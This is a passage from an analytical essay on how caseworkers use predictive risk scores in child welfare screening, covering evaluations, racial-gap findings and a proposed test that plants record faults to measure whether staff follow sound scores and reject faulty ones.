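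The fading is just as hard to interpret. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that office routines and workers' discretion limited the tool's influence. Alternatively, staff may have learned in the mornings which kinds of family score low and applied this in the afternoons. That would shrink the gap between sessions even though the tool was affecting more decisions than before. As in Larimer, one of the tool's developers was involved, this time as an author.

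*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised trial in Northampton County in which supervisors received the score along with the usual case records for some of 4,752 child referrals. Access to the score increased services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment.

Fewer later reports may mean that children were safer. However, a child in foster care has less contact with the reported household, so the placements themselves could have reduced later reports. If the model predicts placement, the extra placements would also make it look more accurate, whether or not those children needed to leave home.

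A working paper, *Routinized Deference* (2025), gives a much less favourable account of how staff use these tools. It uses national child protection data from 2010 to 2023 to compare places before and after they adopted predictive screening. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. Its proposed explanation is that workers short of time routinely defer to the algorithm and do less analysis of their own.

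That could happen, but a fall in confirmed cases is weak evidence for it, because national statistics cannot show how anyone reached a decision. Staff who thought carefully but gave more weight to long-run risk might also investigate more families whose present allegation is hard to prove. Larimer's results also point in the opposite direction, since investigators there found more injuries when teams had the score. The working paper covers many more places, though, and a tool that helps in one well-prepared county could encourage deference elsewhere.

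### Who narrowed the racial gap in Allegheny County

Staff also depart from scores that contain no technical error, which can affect how equally an agency treats families. Researchers disagree about what accounts for a smaller racial gap in Allegheny County.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, credit the workers with narrowing the racial gap in screen-in rates. Using data from the tool's first two years, they calculated that the gap between Black and White children would have been 20 percentage points if the county had automatically followed the score. The gap was 9 points in the decisions that staff actually made with the tool.

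*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions before and after the tool's launch, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The paper credits the tool with reducing this gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

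| Who decides | Gap in screen-in rates between Black and White children |
|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 11 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 20 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 9 points in Cheng and colleagues' data; about 8 points if 3.3 is subtracted from the earlier gap of 11 |

These figures are only roughly comparable because the periods and methods differ, but they do not contradict each other. Staff with the tool had a smaller gap than either staff without it or the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the tool alone is theoretical, because the county never intended to use it without people. That is a fair objection to treating the tool's 20-point gap as a realistic alternative. The comparison still shows that the workers' disagreements with the tool, taken together, made decisions more equal than they would have been if based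 on the scores alone.

It is less clear that the tool narrowed the gap by helping staff understand risk. The effect was strongest for high-risk reports, where the software usually preselects "screen in". De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the launch, staff screened in more of the reports that deserved the mandatory label for both groups, and the increase was slightly larger for White children. Part of the narrowing may therefore have come from staff accepting the default for White families they would once have screened out. This could be an improvement if those families had been getting too little attention, but staff can accept a default without knowing how the model works.

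The two teams also judge accuracy differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues judge mistakes by whether the child was later removed from home, and find that needless investigations and missed cases both became less common for Black and White children. Cheng and colleagues agree that the tool predicts the outcomes it was trained on better than workers do. But their interviews suggest that workers often have other goals, such as addressing a child's immediate safety, that counting removals can miss.

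Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan lead the programme behind these tools, so their study would be more persuasive if an unconnected team repeated it, as would the other evaluations with ties to the developers. Cheng and colleagues also describe an evaluation that the county commissioned from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, which had more mixed results. The tool increased accuracy for children whom staff screened in and may have slightly reduced it for those they screened out. It narrowed the racial gap in screen-in rates but may have widened the racial gap in accuracy.

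### When giving up on a tool is right

All these evaluations concern tools that agencies kept. Cheng and colleagues report that child welfare agencies in Illinois and Los Angeles County dropped privately built algorithms after brief trials because the error rates were high and the agencies could not see how the tools worked. The Illinois tool was called Rapid Safety Feedback.

A high error rate is a reason to stop using a tool, while secrecy is a reason to withhold trust until somebody has checked the tool, since a secret model may still be accurate. If the error rates were as bad as the agencies found, a worker who disregarded the scores was showing appropriate distrust, but an agency with a usage target like the one evaluators suggested to Allegheny would have counted that worker as a problem.

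After rejecting one algorithm, Los Angeles adopted a different tool from the team that built Allegheny's, which is at least consistent with judging each tool on its merits. But agencies made these decisions, and an agency can collect hundreds of cases and count the errors. Neither withdrawal shows that caseworkers had noticed the scores were poor, or how long it would have taken them to notice.

### What better outcomes say about understanding

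The Larimer trial is good evidence that a working score can help teams protect children, but it provides much less evidence about whether those teams would notice if the score stopped working. The reason can be seen in the model of decisions that Grimon and Mills use.

If a worker puts a weight w on what she sees of a case and the rest on the average risk of all children, her average squared error is

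(1 − w)² × variance of true risk + w² × variance of the noise

Suppose true risk varies between children with a variance of 4. Without a score, the noise in what a caseworker sees also has a variance of 4. A working score reduces the noise variance to 1, and a broken one leaves it at 4. The best weight on what she sees is therefore 0.8 with a working score, and 0.5 with a broken score or no score.

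| Situation | Weight on what she sees | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Working score | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Broken score, and she notices | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Broken score, and she does not notice | 0.8 | 2.72 |

The Larimer trial compared the first two rows of the table. In both, a worker who checks the score's reliability would do as well as one who trusts it blindly, so a benefit of any size could not have shown which of the two the workers were doing.

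Poor results would not prove that caseworkers misunderstood the score. They may understand it perfectly and still change no decisions because the case files already contained the same information. Or they may have good reason to investigate a family but no service to offer it.

Allegheny's fault is closer to the last two rows, because some of its scores really were broken. Staff often decided well anyway, most likely because they could still read the correct records themselves. That protection depends on staff continuing to open the files. In Larimer, the score may have helped partly by saving teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history. A team that relied on the score for this and stopped looking up the history could lose its best chance of noticing that the stepfather's file was missing.

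## How to test whether an explanation worked

An agency can test whether staff would notice if the stepfather's file were missing. It can remove some records from old reports and ask staff to decide the reports before and after a briefing on the score. Allegheny's software fault was an accidental version of this test, but it had no comparison group.

### Building the test

The county can begin by asking staff how someone would behave differently if the training had worked, as Kawakami and colleagues suggest. For a risk score, a reasonable answer is that a caseworker would follow sound scores and set faulty ones aside. The test below is a proposal, though researchers have tried most of its parts on other tasks.

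Suppose Douglas County has a new briefing. It randomly picks half of its screening teams to attend now, and the rest attend a month later. Everyone takes the test at the start and again just before the second group attends. The county assigns whole teams rather than individuals because colleagues would pass on what they had learned.

| Part of the test | Example | What the county records |
|---|---|---|
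| Facts about the tool | "Of 100 children who score 20, how many are removed from home within two years?" "Does a parent's drink-driving conviction raise the score?" | Share of right answers |
| Guessing scores | Read a file, write down a score, then see the real one | Average distance from the real score |
| Finding record errors | Twenty files, ten with a planted fault such as a missing date of birth | Faults found, and sound files wrongly flagged |
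| Deciding reports | Decide, see the score, then decide again | Both decisions, for sound and faulty scores |
| Confidence | "How likely is it that this score used complete records?" (0 to 100) | Average answer for sound and for faulty scores |

The right answers to the first two questions are 35 and no. Staff should write their answers in their own words, because a list of options gives hints. Guessing scores should count the least, since Allegheny's screeners were often good at it even though they knew little about how the tool worked.

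A worker who flags all twenty files will find every planted fault, so the county has to count false alarms too. If she flags eight of the ten faulty files (80%) and three of the ten sound ones (30%), the difference is 50 percentage points. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also counted the two kinds of mistake separately. Participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. The study counted missed errors as overreliance and needless corrections as underreliance. People were generally less accurate on the tasks that contained errors.

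Staff confidence should also be compared between sound and faulty scores. If staff rate their confidence at 80 on average for sound scores and 78 for faulty ones, it is almost no help in deciding which scores to check.

### Two briefings compared

The decisions workers make matter most. In an invented example, ten workers each decide whether to investigate or close ten old reports, for 100 decisions in total. Every report has either a clearly high score, which suggests investigating, or a clearly low one, which suggests closing, although no real Douglas County score requires a team to act. The score suggests the right decision in 70 cases and the wrong one in the other 30, where the county has planted a fault. Briefing A is a polished demonstration of the tool's successes, while Briefing B teaches staff to check which records the tool has matched.

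| Invented results | Before | After briefing A | After briefing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound scores followed (of 70) | 56 | 63 | 63 |
| Faulty scores followed (of 30) | 12 | 21 | 6 |
| Scores accepted in total | 68 | 84 | 69 |
| Right decisions | 74 | 72 | 87 |
| Following gap | 40 points | 20 points | 70 points |

Right decisions are the sound scores that staff followed plus the faulty ones they rejected, so before the briefing there were 56 + 18 = 74. The last row is

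following gap = share of sound scores followed − share of faulty scores followed

which before the briefing is 80% − 40% = 40 points.

An agency that counted how often staff accepted the score would choose briefing A, which raises acceptance from 68 to 84 but leads to two fewer correct decisions. Briefing B hardly changes acceptance but leads to 13 more correct decisions.

Briefing A would probably score higher on a satisfaction survey as well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). But people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. Briefing B teaches staff to look at the evidence, so its success could lower its survey score.

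The gap between how often staff follow sound scores and how often they follow faulty ones is also close to a direct measure of justified trust, which should fall when the tool gets worse. Suppose the share of faulty scores rises from 10% to 50%, and staff keep treating sound and faulty scores as they did in the test. Acceptance would fall from 88% to 80% among staff given briefing A, and from 83% to 55% among those given briefing B. The drop equals the gap multiplied by the rise in the share of faulty scores, so staff with a gap of zero would trust a broken tool as much as a working one.

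The count of right decisions is less dependable, because it changes with the number of faults the county plants. If only 6% of scores were faulty, staff would decide about 79 of 100 reports correctly before any briefing, 86 after A and 89 after B, so briefing A would look like a success. Briefing A does more good than harm at these rates whenever fewer than a quarter of scores are faulty, if all mistakes count equally. But closing a report on a child in danger is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit, so the county should look at which mistakes each briefing adds.

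*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists studies that report the rates of following sound and faulty scores separately, add up the two kinds of correct reliance (following sound scores and rejecting faulty ones), take a ratio of the rates, or treat them as two dimensions. Adding up correct reliance ranks briefings in the same order as the gap between the two rates. A ratio can mislead, because staff who follow 9% of sound scores and 1% of faulty ones have a ratio of 9, twice briefing B's 4.5, yet ignore nearly every score.

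*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell good signals from bad. This distinction helps to diagnose briefing A. Staff who accept 84 scores when only 70 are sound must make at least 14 mistakes, however well they choose. They made 28, so the other 14 came from choosing the wrong scores to accept. Telling staff to be more sceptical might reduce the mistakes that come from accepting too many scores, but to choose better they need to know what to check.

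### What staff would have decided alone

A worker who ends up agreeing with a faulty score may have made the same mistake before she saw it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide once without the advice and once with it. They leave out cases where the first decision already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. That leaves two measures:

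relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after sound advice / all wrong first decisions that met sound advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite faulty advice / all right first decisions that met faulty advice

To apply these to the invented example, suppose the workers' first decisions were right in 50 of the 70 sound cases and in 25 of the 30 faulty ones, and that neither briefing changed this. Suppose also that nobody abandoned a decision the score supported.

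| Invented results | Before | After briefing A | After briefing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected after a sound score (of 20) | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 65% | 65% |
| Right decisions kept despite a faulty score (of 25) | 18 | 9 | 24 |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 36% | 96% |

Caseworkers' first decisions, made without the score, were right in 75 cases. Seeing the score lowered this to 74 before the briefing and 72 after briefing A, and raised it only after briefing B. On these test cases, the county would have done slightly better to hide the score unless caseworkers had received briefing B.

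Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with the advice do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. In this example, caseworkers alone would get 75 decisions right and the score alone would get 70, so caseworkers with the score must get more than 75. The paper also offers a shortcut formula, but it compares the assisted people only with the AI. Briefing A would pass that test with 72 right decisions, even though caseworkers would do better without the score, so an agency should make both comparisons.

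### Evaluations that have used these measures

In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice on the 16 test reviews was wrong. For some participants, the screen highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 39% with highlighting and 30% without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69% with highlighting and 72% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations seem to have helped people accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice.

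Participants who reported more trust in the AI corrected more of their own mistakes but also abandoned more of their correct answers. If caseworkers reported more trust after a briefing, the county would not know which of these effects it had encouraged.

An overall measure of appropriate reliance can improve even when people don't get measurably better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a measure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

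*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with crowd workers on teaching questions. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. A group with no AI help did significantly better on those questions. A county needs such a group too, because people get some questions wrong even without bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience helped, but not enough for a hospital to depend on it.

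Studies that measure appropriate reliance still rarely use professionals. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used lay participants and seven used a simulated AI.

No published evaluation appears to have used these measures to test child welfare staff before and after a briefing. The screeners who tried *Sibyl* mainly rated how helpful its displays were, and such ratings would not distinguish briefing A from briefing B.

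### Deciding which answers are right

The county can plant faults in test cases, because it then knows what is wrong in each one. It can't use a child's later removal as the answer, because one outcome doesn't show whether a probability was right. To test whether staff understand the percentages, it can ask about groups, such as how many of 100 children with a given score are removed, and check the answers against pooled records.

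Planting a fault ensures that the score is wrong, but someone still has to judge what the team should have decided. Several experienced supervisors could each read the complete file and decide independently, without seeing the score. If they disagreed about a report, the county could exclude it from the test.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how much an answer key can affect measured overreliance. Under the original key for 50 medical images, participants over-relied on the AI in 15.6% of cases. The figure fell to 11.4% when the researchers dropped 23 ambiguous images, and to 7.8% when they corrected the key for the remaining 27. Ambiguous images and errors in the key had therefore accounted for half of the apparent overreliance. Dropping ambiguous reports has a drawback in screening, though, because the score seemed to help Larimer's teams most with complicated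 reports.

A panel can also share the profession's bad habits, so the results on planted faults are the most reliable part of the test. The county should report separately on cases where the tool worked correctly but its score was irrelevant, such as a child with no history who describes sexual abuse, because workers need different knowledge to handle them.

### From test cases to real calls

De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that call screeners may treat a hypothetical call in a test differently from a real allegation. Screeners could be more careful because someone is marking their answers, or less careful because they know no child will come to harm.

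Written cases also leave out much of the job. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised evidence on language models that help doctors with diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, where the doctor doesn't have to gather information during a conversation. A test for screeners has the same limitation if it starts from a finished report. The county can at least reproduce the time pressure by allowing about twelve minutes per case, which is how long its teams spend on a report. Ten cases would then take two hours.

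A test in which 30% of scores are faulty may also make staff unusually suspicious. The county could start with several cases that have sound scores, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and explain the planted faults after the test so that staff don't get a false idea of how often the real tool fails. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how people's reliance on an AI changes when some of the outcomes it predicts are more common than others, which is a reason to vary how many test reports deserve an investigation.

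Asking workers to decide before they see the score can change the behaviour that the county wants to measure. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who first decide alone may rely less on bad advice, but may also cling to their own answer. This isn't a problem in Douglas County, where real teams also decide first. In Larimer, the test would add a step that real meetings lack. Larimer could instead show each report with the score to some workers and without it to others, then compare the two groups.

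### How many workers the test needs

Small groups give imprecise estimates. In the invented example, staff followed 12 of 30 faulty scores (40%) before briefing B and 6 of 30 (20%) after it. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 25% to 58% before the briefing and 10% to 37% after it.

A county can calculate in advance how many decisions it needs. Suppose it wants to compare the briefed and unbriefed groups after the briefing, and expects them to follow 20% and 40% of faulty scores. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

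n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04, or about 79 decisions on faulty scores.

Decisions by the same worker tend to be similar, so ten decisions by one worker provide less information than one decision each by ten workers. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of faulty cases per worker and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same worker. The table assumes ρ is 0.2.

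| Faulty cases per worker | Workers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37 |
| 10 | 22 |
| 30 | 18 |

Adding cases per worker soon stops helping, because each group would need 16 people even if each worker reviewed unlimited cases. Assigning whole teams to groups increases the number of workers needed, while comparing each worker with her own earlier results could reduce it. Allegheny had 21 call screeners when evaluators surveyed them in 2016, so even a large county may have too few to run the test alone. Counties with similar tools, and the federally funded pilots that deal with hotline calls, could use a common set of cases and pool their results.

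Medical researchers also face the problem of small samples. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents and used corrections for small samples, but still calls for larger studies to check its result on training level. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 physicians and found no significant difference in how much senior and less senior doctors benefited (p = 0.10), but cautions that this does not prove they benefited equally. Likewise, a county that finds no significant difference between two briefings should not conclude that they work equally well.

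A team of eight can still learn something without statistics. If six of them wrongly write that criminal records raise the score, the trainer knows what to correct.

### Testing again

People may improve on a second test because they remember the first. In the orthopaedic study, physicians reviewed the same 40 cases before and after they saw the AI's help, on the same day, so part of any improvement could have come from a second look. A county should prepare two sets of reports and have half of the staff start with one set and half with the other.

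The comparison group deals with the remaining practice effect:

effect of the briefing = change in the briefed group − change in the unbriefed group

If the following gap rises from 40 to 70 points among briefed staff and from 40 to 50 among unbriefed staff, the briefing added 20 of the 30 points.

Results also go out of date when the model changes, as Allegheny's did in 2018. Before a new version goes live, an agency should rewrite the factual questions, recalculate the scores in its test cases, and retest staff.

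Turnover is easier to overlook. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, about 42% of those who attended a briefing will still be there three years later. Their replacements may never have learned to screen without the score. An agency could test new recruits when they start and compare the decisions they make before seeing a score with those of longer-serving staff.

Regular small tests would show whether a skill lasts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians who used software that checks their work and gives a red alert for serious problems. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. It stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't see them, which makes it more likely that the alerts caused the improvement. A county could give each screener a few new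 reports with planted faults every quarter and compare recently briefed staff with those still waiting for a refresher. The faults need to change each time, because a screener who has learned to look for missing dates of birth may not notice that a client's identification number appears twice.
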